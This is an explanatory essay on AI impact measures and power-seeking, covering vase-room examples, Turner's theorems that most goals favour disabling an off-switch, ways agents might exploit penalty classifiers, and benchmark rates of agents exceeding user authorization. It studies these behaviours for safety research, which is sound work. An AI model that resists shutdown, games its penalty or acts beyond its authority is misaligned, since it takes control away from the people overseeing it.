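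An impact measure can sometimes work without information about what people want. Suppose the robot has two auxiliary goals, to end with a whole vase and to end with a broken one. If we ignore delays, the robot can achieve either goal both at the start and after going round the vase. After breaking the vase, it can achieve only the second, an average loss of 0.5 across the two goals. Penalizing that loss protects the vase even if nobody knows which goal the owner has. But somebody had to choose goals about the vase, and a value-free definition couldn't depend on that choice.

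### A push on the Earth

An impact measure that detects a disaster must also rank it above changes nobody minds. Naiff and Goel retell an example by Armstrong in which a physical measure gets this ranking wrong. An AI notices that its work has pushed the Earth very slightly, and it can estimate that the push will significantly shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. All living people together weigh roughly 4 × 10^11 kilograms, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. If impact is the amount of matter that ends up somewhere else, killing everyone has a trivial impact compared with shifting the orbits. Killing everyone would even reduce the measured impact if it helped to cancel the push.

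Discounting handles this particular case with little drawback. If an effect loses a millionth of its weight for each year of delay, the weight of an effect a billion years away shrinks by a factor of about e^1000, while an effect a century away loses only a ten-thousandth of its weight. Choosing that rate requires a judgment about which parts of the future matter, but hardly a detailed account of human values.

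The agent's limited foresight also helps, because Armstrong and Levinstein compare probabilities, which leaves out most effects the agent can't predict. This protection weakens as agents get better at prediction, and the AI in the orbit example can predict the orbits. In *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, an online discussion that Turner started, Krakovna also worried that an agent may cause unpredictable effects on purpose if they carry no penalty. The easiest remedy she could see was to restrict the agent's ability to model what its actions do, which would also make the agent less useful.

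Many effects that nobody minds happen soon, so discounting doesn't remove them. In the same discussion, Filan observed that merely running a computer that does something important disturbs the weather and changes when people do things, which affects whom they meet and which children they have. He found it hard to see how an impact measure could work unless it described the world much as people do when they judge outcomes.

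Designers still have to choose variables carefully, however many they use. Suppose a designer records the temperature at a million random points inside the Earth to avoid any bias towards human concerns. Only about five of those points would lie within ten metres of the surface, so the end of life there would barely change the recorded temperatures. The air pressure in Dhaka is a far better variable, but a designer thinks of it because people live in Dhaka.

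### Thirty heaps of shards

Relative reachability needs no list of important variables, but it does need a list of states. The vase room has only two states with a broken vase, but real shards can lie in many ways. Replace each broken state with thirty, one for each arrangement of the shards, and let the robot push the shards from any arrangement into any other. The room now has 3 + 60 = 63 states. Breaking the vase still cuts off only the three states in which it is whole, so the undiscounted penalty falls from 3/5 to

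3/63 ≈ 0.05.

The room, the robot and the owner are the same as before. With m arrangements the penalty is 3/(3 + 2m), and the robot goes round the vase only if the weight β exceeds 0.09 + 0.06m. The threshold is 0.15 for the coarse description, which has one arrangement, and 1.89 for the fine one, which has thirty. A robot with β = 1 therefore spares the vase under the coarse description and breaks it under the fine one.

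Other descriptions raise the penalty instead:

| Description of the room | States cut off by breaking the vase | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One broken state for each side | 3 of 5 | 0.60 |
| Thirty heaps of shards, which the robot can rearrange | 3 of 63 | 0.05 |
| Thirty heaps of shards, which stay as they fall | 61 of 63 | 0.97 |
| Thirty flower arrangements in a whole vase, one heap of shards | 90 of 92 | 0.98 |

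(The third row assumes that the robot can choose how the shards fall.)

Krakovna and colleagues average over all states with equal weights, so the result depends on how the designer counts states. A larger β would protect the vase again under the description with 63 states, but it would also multiply the penalty for every other irreversible change, and each of those has its own share of the states. The designer could instead average over groups of states, such as "vase whole" and "vase broken", so that the arrangement of the shards no longer mattered. To do that, the designer has to know that a vase and a heap of shards belong in different groups and that two different heaps belong in the same one.

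### Goals about air

Random auxiliary rewards don't remove the dependence on the description. Krakovna expected that, in the real world, random goals would mostly reward particular configurations of air molecules. The vase room shows the effect on a small scale. Take random rewards between 0 and 1 and a very patient robot again, so that only the best state it can reach matters. The average best of n such rewards is n/(n + 1), which makes it easy to calculate how much an event lowers the reward per step that the robot can attain:

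| Event | Average drop with 5 states | Average drop with 63 states |
|---|---|---|
| The vase breaks | 0.167 | 0.0008 |
| The robot gets stuck for good on the left, with the vase whole | 0.333 | 0.484 |

Under the finer description, the drop for the vase is more than 200 times smaller. The chance that none of five random goals registers the breakage rises from 1% to 78%, because nearly all random goals now favour some heap of shards.

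The example of the robot that gets stuck partly supports the reply that goals are correlated. An agent that can no longer act does worse at almost any goal, however finely the designer describes the world. Likewise, an agent that gains control of nearly everything should do better at almost any goal. The second premise is therefore fairly strong for changes in the agent's own power but weak for changes to a particular object that people value.

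Krakovna considered limiting what the agent can perceive. If it can't see air molecules, states that differ only in the air look the same to it, as they do to people. But people also can't see some poisonous gases, which a careful agent should be able to detect. She thought it would be difficult to filter out irrelevant factors automatically, and that a measure both useful and free of values might be impossible.

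She was more hopeful about the problem that every action, including doing nothing, is irreversible in a chaotic world. An agent can't keep the exact present state reachable, but it can preserve its ability to achieve a set of goals. A goal that rewards the presence of a vase becomes harder to satisfy once the vase breaks, even if the air, the weather and everything else also differ. This works only if the set contains such goals and irrelevant ones don't outweigh them.

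### What makes something a big deal

In *Deducing Impact*, part of the illustrated series *Reframing Impact*, Turner (2019) asks why some events seem like a big deal, having come to think that researchers were wrong to start by asking how much the world changes. A traffic jam matters a great deal to a commuter who is late and hardly at all to anyone else. If the Sun exploded, it would matter to almost any agent on Earth, whatever its goals, but not to an alien asleep in another solar system. Impact also depends on expectations. For people who had grown up knowing that the Sun was about to explode, the explosion would have no impact, while news that it would not happen would have a large one.

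His answer, in *Attainable Utility Theory*, is that an event has an impact on someone if it changes their ability to get what they want. In the notation of value functions, if V_i is the most that person i expects to be able to attain by their own standards, the impact on them is

V_i(after the event) − V_i(before it).

When a commenter wondered whether this was a tautology, Turner agreed that it was. He still thought it was worth saying, because almost all earlier writing on impact had overlooked that people want an AI to leave them able to get what they want.

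Other commenters looked for exceptions. One pointed out that a passenger's address completely changes what a taxi driver does next, though no address is better for the driver than another. Turner replied that the driver has learned something but has not been affected in the sense he meant. A second commenter imagined the destruction of a distant planet whose joys and sufferings exactly cancel out by one's own moral standards, and felt that this would still be a big deal. Turner didn't share the feeling and acknowledged that the emotion he was describing might differ between people. His narrower sense seems right for a safety penalty, since there is no reason to penalise a robot for news that only changes someone's route.

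This definition depends on human values more than any of the others, because V_i contains everything that person i wants. The part of impact that Turner calls objective might be measurable without knowing what people want. It matters to almost any agent in the same position, as the explosion of the Sun would. The traffic jam belongs to the other part, which matters only to agents with particular goals. The first premise amounts to the claim that disasters have a large objective part. This is plausible for death and for the loss of all resources, since an agent can achieve few goals after either.

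However, the condition "in the same position" is a serious limitation. Attainable utility preservation measures what the robot can attain, and a robot doesn't need to breathe. If the oxygen disappeared from the atmosphere, people would lose almost everything they could attain, but the robot might lose very little, so the penalty could be small. A designer can correct this by adding auxiliary goals that require living people, but choosing those goals relies on the human judgment that people matter.

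### Borrowing people's concepts

Naiff and Goel conclude that a concept of low impact should be based on values, but they expect impact to be easier to learn than values as a whole. One reason is that the learned measure has to be accurate only for changes below the limit the designer tolerates. Above that limit, it only has to be good enough to steer the agent back. Overstating an impact also makes the agent less useful, but not more dangerous. Rough proxies can also work. For example, people may not care about the Moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would affect many things they do care about.

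People may also agree more about impact than about value. Naiff and Goel note that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was impactful, though not on whether it was good. When two people's impact ratings, d_A and d_B, differ, Naiff and Goel suggest using the higher one, max(d_A, d_B). This is cautious for two people but could paralyse an agent that serves millions, since anyone who considered a trivial change momentous could block that change.

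A model that has already learned how the world works could supply much of the missing description. Naiff and Goel propose training such a model first and then training a separate classifier on people's ratings of impact, which leaves the model's own concepts unchanged. This is probably the best practical answer to the problem of the shards. A model trained on human language and pictures is likely to have a concept of a broken vase that covers all thirty heaps, without anyone having to write it down. The concept still comes from people, so the resulting measure isn't value-free.

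Naiff and Goel warn that an agent may learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. They also worry that as the agent's understanding of the world improves, a measure may stop matching what people mean by impact. They compare this to a person who loses their religious faith and comes to see private blasphemy, once a grave matter, as trivial.

Another participant in the discussion Turner started suggested asking people how different two situations are, instead of which is better, and using the answers to train the agent's description of the world. Filan suspected that this would need about as much human input as value learning, in which case designers could use value learning instead of an impact measure. Krakovna thought a measure doesn't have to be value-free, as long as designing it is easier than learning values in general. She thought that inferring preferences from the state of a room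 plausibly met this condition, because the robot learns what to leave alone without human feedback.

### How much each definition needs to know

The value-free argument therefore supports only a weaker conclusion than the one it draws. To penalise disasters, a designer needs a description of the world that includes the conditions of human life and gives them some weight, which is much less than a full account of what people want. Whether such a penalty would leave room for useful work is a separate question. Shah, quoted by a participant in the same discussion, expected a strong trade-off.

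The definitions differ widely in what somebody has to decide or find out about what matters:

| Definition of impact | Information about what matters |
|---|---|
| Amount of matter displaced | none, so a shifted orbit outranks human extinction |
| Changes in the probabilities of listed variables | which variables to list, and how finely to divide their values |
| Relative reachability | which differences make two states distinct |
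| Attainable utility with random goals | which differences the goals can depend on |
| Attainable utility with chosen goals | a sample of things worth being able to do |
| Ability to do future tasks | how likely each task is |
| State or goal weights learned from people | evidence of how much people mind each loss |
| Harm, or loss of other people's expected reward | the utilities of the people affected, and what to compare them with |

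An heirloom and a cheap copy can be the same size, stand in the same place and break in the same way. An impact measure that uses random goals or weights states equally would normally penalize breaking either one by the same amount. To protect the heirloom more, the agent needs information about the heirloom's owner.

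## Whether limiting impact is enough for a safe and useful agent

Even if an impact measure gave a high number to every disaster and a low number to changes nobody minds, an agent that kept the number low might still do harm or do nothing useful.

### Catastrophe and power

Turner's case for safety starts from a definition. A catastrophe for someone is an event that destroys their ability to get what they want. An asteroid strike is an "objective" catastrophe because it does this to almost every agent at once, whether person, trout or robot. Turner conjectured that when a badly chosen goal makes a catastrophe the best policy, the usual reason is that the agent gains power by it. A paperclip maximiser has nothing against people, but it can use their land and energy. The argument has two steps:

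1. As long as people keep control over the future, they can still get much of what they want.
2. Realistically, an agent has a reason to take that control only if doing so gives it power for its own goal.

If both steps hold, a penalty on gaining power removes the motive for catastrophe, and nobody has to tell the agent what people value. Turner supports the first step by arguing that people with energy, time and competence can build a good future from many starting points. He allows exceptions to the second step. An agent whose goal was to harm people would have a motive other than gaining power, and an AI that mismanaged an electrical grid could start a nuclear war by mistake.

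### Why most goals favour power

In his thesis, Turner proved that, in a range of situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open and avoids shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out the definition behind this result:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ V(s) − r(s) ],

where the average runs over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting r(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, and the factor in front keeps the number finite as γ approaches 1.

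If rewards in the vase room are independent and random between 0 and 1, a very patient robot has a power of 5/6 while it can reach all five states, 2/3 after it breaks the vase, and 1/2 once it is permanently off.

In the theorems, "most" means most of the ways to assign a given set of rewards to the states. Suppose the owner is about to switch the robot off. The robot can allow this and stay in a single "off" state for ever, or disable the switch and move freely among the five states of the room. Six different rewards can be assigned to these six states in 720 ways. The patient robot accepts shutdown only if the off state has the highest reward, which happens in 120 of them. In the other 600, or five sixths, it disables the switch.

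The general theorem compares two actions that lead to regions the agent can't enter by any other action. If the first region contains a relabelled copy of everything the second offers, at least as many reward assignments favour the first action as favour the second. Turner later extended the result to many non-optimal decision-makers and showed that the share of power-seeking cases grows with the amount of power at stake.

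### What the theorems leave open

Thorstad objects that the argument for this danger requires a much stronger claim, that agents will pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Most people find money useful, but few would rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other things.

He also objects to the counting. A robot that gets its highest reward for being off will accept shutdown, regardless of what it would do if its rewards were swapped around. The count matters only if training could easily have produced the swapped versions, and the theorems don't establish that.

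Thorstad's "Dreamland" example shows the same difficulty by replacing the off state with a large closed network of harmless states, in which the agent might count sheep. If the vase room has fifty of these states, one of them gets the highest reward in 50 of every 55 cases, so 91% of the reward assignments now favour a kind of shutdown. A possible reply is that a sophisticated agent would value all fifty about equally. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply, but anyone who gives it must accept that counting states reveals little about what an agent will do. Relative reachability had the same problem with the thirty heaps of shards.

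In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that even randomly chosen desires would bias an agent towards some choices, such as those that leave less to chance and those that preserve its desires. But according to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people might close off options, since it could leave the agent with fewer agents to interact with.

These objections concern how often an agent would seek dangerous amounts of power. Neither they nor the theorems establish whether a penalty on power would stop an agent that did. The theorems show that power helps with most goals, but the argument that a penalty would make an agent safe assumes that little can go badly wrong unless the agent gains power.

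*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) provides some support for that claim. In its model, a capable agent maximises a fixed proxy reward that scores outcomes and only approximates the true reward. The paper gives conditions under which this tends to end in catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because causing a catastrophe requires competence. For example, a coding agent that made random changes to an electricity grid's software would struggle to get even one accepted. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount averts catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

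That result supports limiting power, though it concerns capability rather than a penalty. The negative result doesn't rule out an impact penalty, because it assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy carries no information about the environment. A penalty with an inaction baseline carries such information, since it depends on what would happen without the agent.

### Harm that needs little power

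A care robot could give one patient a fatal dose without gaining or losing much power. The robot would need even less power to publish someone's private letters. Turner's argument covers neither case because he set out to explain catastrophes. To make the robot safe in the ordinary sense, a designer therefore needs something besides a limit on power.

Catastrophe may also come from many weak systems. Turner opens his thesis with a future in which thousands of narrow AI systems compete for people's attention and resources, and nobody can remove them. In this future, humanity has effectively lost control, although no single system has taken it.

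A commenter on Turner's first proposal thought people were more likely to lose control gradually than suddenly, as AI made the world change faster and faster until they could no longer steer it. The commenter asked how this would involve more impact than the help people want from AI. Turner replied that limits on each agent could slow this process if the agents' combined impact was no larger than the sum of their separate limits. That condition can fail, as it did when the hundred farm robots drained a reservoir even though each had a penalty of zero.

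### What training produces

The power argument also treats the agent as a maximiser of the penalised reward. Turner later criticised his own writing for treating agents this way. Reward changes a system's behaviour during training, but the system need not end up with reward as its goal. Turner's thesis describes agents that learn to stay alive, gather resources and form coalitions because doing so improved their results in training. An impact penalty would influence such agents during training, but they might not avoid impact in new situations.

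Researchers call choosing a good objective "outer alignment" and getting a trained system to pursue it "inner alignment". *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* rates impact measures as unpromising for both. It suggests another use for a better understanding of impact. If people could split a model into an optimisation procedure and an objective, they could check separately that the procedure favours no particular values and that the objective is acceptable.

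Thorstad is more optimistic about training. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up research, and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that language models don't take a bad goal literally, but a refusal in conversation is a weak guide to what an agent would do under strong pressure to succeed. Turner points out that an AI may know what people want without acting on it.

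### Lowering the weight

A safe agent is of little use if it never acts. A designer could look for a workable penalty weight μ by starting so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering μ until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the designer might lower μ a million times while the agent still does nothing, and with the next step skip every value at which it is both safe and useful.

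A small example shows how narrow the safe range can be. The agent can stand idle, with no reward and no impact. It can follow a careful plan with a reward of 0.5 and an impact of 1, or a dangerous plan with a reward of 1 and a larger impact. It maximises reward minus μ times impact:

| Impact of the dangerous plan | Weights at which the agent picks the careful plan |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.056 to 0.5 |
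| 2.1 | 0.455 to 0.5 |
| 1.5 | none |

In the second case, a designer who tries μ values of 0.65, 0.55 and 0.45 gets an idle agent at the first two and a dangerous one at 0.45. In the third case, smaller steps don't help, because the agent switches directly from idleness to the dangerous plan when μ drops below 0.667. There is a value of μ at which the agent chooses the careful plan only if that plan earns more reward per unit of impact than the dangerous one.

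This is one reason to cap the task reward at a level the agent can nearly reach by modest means. If the careful plan earned 0.95, the agent would choose it in the third case for any μ between 0.1 and 0.95.

Lindner and colleagues point out that a penalty weight can take the place of a constraint. In the third case, no penalty weight would make the agent choose the careful plan, but the constraint "impact at most 1" would, provided it applied to every outcome. If it applied only to the average, the agent could carry out the dangerous plan with probability 2/3 and otherwise do nothing. Its average impact would be exactly 1, and its average reward would be 0.667, compared with 0.5 for the careful plan.

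Armstrong and Levinstein's deeper worry is that there may be no safe weight for the impact penalty. If people notice that the AI has done anything, the news could spread and affect economic policy, philosophy and the future of AI. Any useful action would then have a large impact, and the agent's only alternative would be to do nothing.

### Letting one effect through

Designers can't list every harm in advance, but they usually know what benefit they want. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore propose exempting the intended effect from the impact penalty.

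In the simplest version, the AI sends a message O, and the penalty compares worlds in which that same message went out:

R = max_w | P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O) |.

As before, X means that the AI started, and V_w is the list of measured quantities. A backup system sends a random message if the AI is off, so that every message has some probability in both cases. The AI now has no reason to influence the world except through its message. But the message carries no penalty. If the message contained plans for a weapon and somebody built the weapon, the same would happen in the comparison world, so R would not register it.

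A second version exempts success from the penalty instead of the message. Suppose the AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and a random process picks one if the AI is off. A year later, if the chosen stock has beaten all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. This announcement, A, replaces O in the formula. The AI's world must then resemble one in which the owners got lucky. Such luck has a probability of 1/1000, so that world isn't especially strange, and the AI can make success far more likely without a penalty for the success itself.

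This works only for results that could plausibly happen by chance, which is why Armstrong and Levinstein want the probability of A without the AI not to be too low. A random text is extremely unlikely to contain a cure for cancer. If the chance is one in 10^30, and the chance that the owners announce a cure by mistake is one in a million, then in nearly every world where they announce a cure without the AI, the announcement is a mistake. The AI would have to make its own world resemble a world with a mistaken announcement.

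The third proposal is the asteroid scheme, in which Alice and Bob each compute one coordinate for a laser and ignore worlds in which the other is on. Alice still has a reason not to hide anything dangerous in her output, because it could do damage even if Bob is off. The scheme suits tasks that can be split into parts that have no effect on their own.

To extend their approach to AIs that can see each other, Armstrong and Levinstein consider having each AI learn general concepts, such as "don't take over the world", for the case where the other is off, then apply them when it is on. But a concept can fit perfectly when the other AI is off and fail when it is on. Their example is "if the other AI is off, nothing happens; if it is on, a nuclear war starts". People find this concept artificial, but there is no easy rule for excluding all such concepts.

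### Value-free, safe and useful

Rohin Shah, who led the work on inferring preferences from the state of a room, doubts that any impact measure can prevent every catastrophic plan and still let the AI do useful things without using information about human values. He has not proved this, but he calls it a compelling general argument that each new proposal should have to answer.

The third condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the task reward is never above 1, and the penalty is 2 for anything other than doing nothing. This measure doesn't depend on human values and prevents every disaster the agent could cause by acting, but the agent never acts. Shah pointed out that it also met nearly all of Turner's criteria for a good measure.

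Shah used AlphaGo, the program that beat champions at the board game Go, to illustrate the conflict between values and safety. If people had cared enormously about remaining the best Go players, building it would have been a catastrophe. A value-free impact measure can't forbid AlphaGo in that world and permit it in ours if the physical events are the same.

Turner had several replies:

- Nobody had yet described a catastrophe for people as they actually are that had a low objective impact.
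- Claims of impossibility had often been wrong. He had worked on his formulation for only two months, and it had already overcome problems that seemed hopeless.
- An AUP agent takes some account of values through people's reactions. If an action would make its owners switch it off, its attainable utility changes and the penalty rises.

Shah welcomed the last point but thought that an agent which relied on it heavily would be a kind of value learner. It would also leave the agent passive in some cases where people wanted help. If an asteroid threatened the Earth, the agent could be penalized for deflecting it even if the agent knew that everyone wanted this.

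If "catastrophe" means anything that some conceivable person would find unbearable, Shah is right almost by definition, since every action would count as one. Turner's position depends on a narrower meaning, the loss of abilities that nearly all goals require. Researchers still disagree about how much useful work an agent can do without coming near such a loss, and nobody has measured this outside small games and simulations.

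Turner later agreed that Shah's three conditions were about right, and Krakovna said on AXRP that she largely shared Shah's doubts. One reason for doubt that Turner gave in *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* was that even a full solution might not help align an AI's values.

Lindner and colleagues describe a similar trade-off from an engineering perspective. The incentive to stay idle in chaotic environments does little harm if the environment is sensitive only to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, because the agent seldom needs them. But if ordinary movement also has large effects, a high weight on the impact penalty stops the agent from moving, while a low weight allows real damage.

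Better prediction makes this worse, but limiting the agent's foresight is a poor remedy, because an agent needs foresight to avoid side effects. Lindner and colleagues still consider impact penalties promising. They recommend that designers test each version on past data and on deliberately extreme cases, as traders do with automated strategies.

### One part of a ranked objective

Nayebi gives the impact penalty a smaller job, as the fourth of five ranked utilities with weights α₁ to α₅. Deference comes first and the task last. The task utility lies between −B and B, and one of the conditions on the weights is

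α₄ > (2B / |c_min|) · α₅.

|c_min| sets the smallest impact that the guarantee covers. If B = 1 and |c_min| = 0.1, the weight on low impact must be more than twenty times the weight on the task. The designer then doesn't have to tune a trade-off, but still has to decide how small an impact is worth preventing.

Nayebi's proof for a single round relies mostly on deference, whose weight alone is enough to exceed everything the agent could gain by acting without permission. The result also holds when learning is imperfect, since the probability of failure is at most a constant times the error.

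The theorem for many rounds is much weaker than it looks. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by B. The margin for impact is less than α₄, and the other conditions make that sum more than 4.5α₄. Both can be true only if γ is below 0.1, which means that the agent gives its next reward less than a tenth of the weight of its present one. The bound on failure also contains the factor

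1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …,

with one term for each round. For γ below 0.1, this factor is above 11,000 after five rounds, so the guarantee means little unless the errors are minute. The theorem also counts any measured impact as a failure, even one that the task requires, such as breaking eggs for an omelette.

Nayebi also proves that once an attacker may have altered an agent, no program can decide in every case whether the agent will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. He expects impact penalties to work for language models over conversations of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), but writes that agents working with tools for hours will need richer training data.

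### Agents that exceed their authority

Tests of language-model agents mostly measure something simpler than impact. Some check for changes that nobody requested. AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps, checks for this "collateral damage". To write such tests, someone has to decide which changes each task allows. Impact measures were supposed to make that unnecessary.

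Other tests check whether the agent had permission for what it did. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) measures how often agents exceed the authority a user gave them. Agents did this in 19.8% of runs on tasks where it caused no direct harm, and these tasks accounted for more than a third of all violations. In matched comparisons, ordinary pressures led to more violations than instructions planted by an attacker.

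Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often (45.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often (8.3%). Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs with a consultation and 21.6% of runs without one, or about 19% overall. Consulting the user may well help prevent this, but the comparison can't prove it, since the models that ask more often may also be more careful in other ways.

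*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests authorization for agents that work inside companies. Its cases include privacy violations and fraud as well as unauthorized actions.

Authority and impact can come apart in either direction:

| What the agent does | Lasting change | Authorized |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a colleague's medical file and does nothing with it | almost none | no |
| Moves a meeting it was told to leave alone, then moves it back | almost none | no |
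| Deletes an old customer database on the owner's orders | large and irreversible | yes |

A violation rate also gives a misread file and an emptied bank account the same weight, whereas an impact measure is supposed to weight them by size. But companies often have written records of who may do what, so authority is much easier to look up than human values.

Restricting an agent to permitted actions protects people less when they haven't thought carefully about what they are permitting. If an owner tells an agent to free up disk space by any means, the agent may be authorized to delete the only copy of the accounts. An impact penalty could still discourage the deletion, as could knowing what the owner wants to keep.
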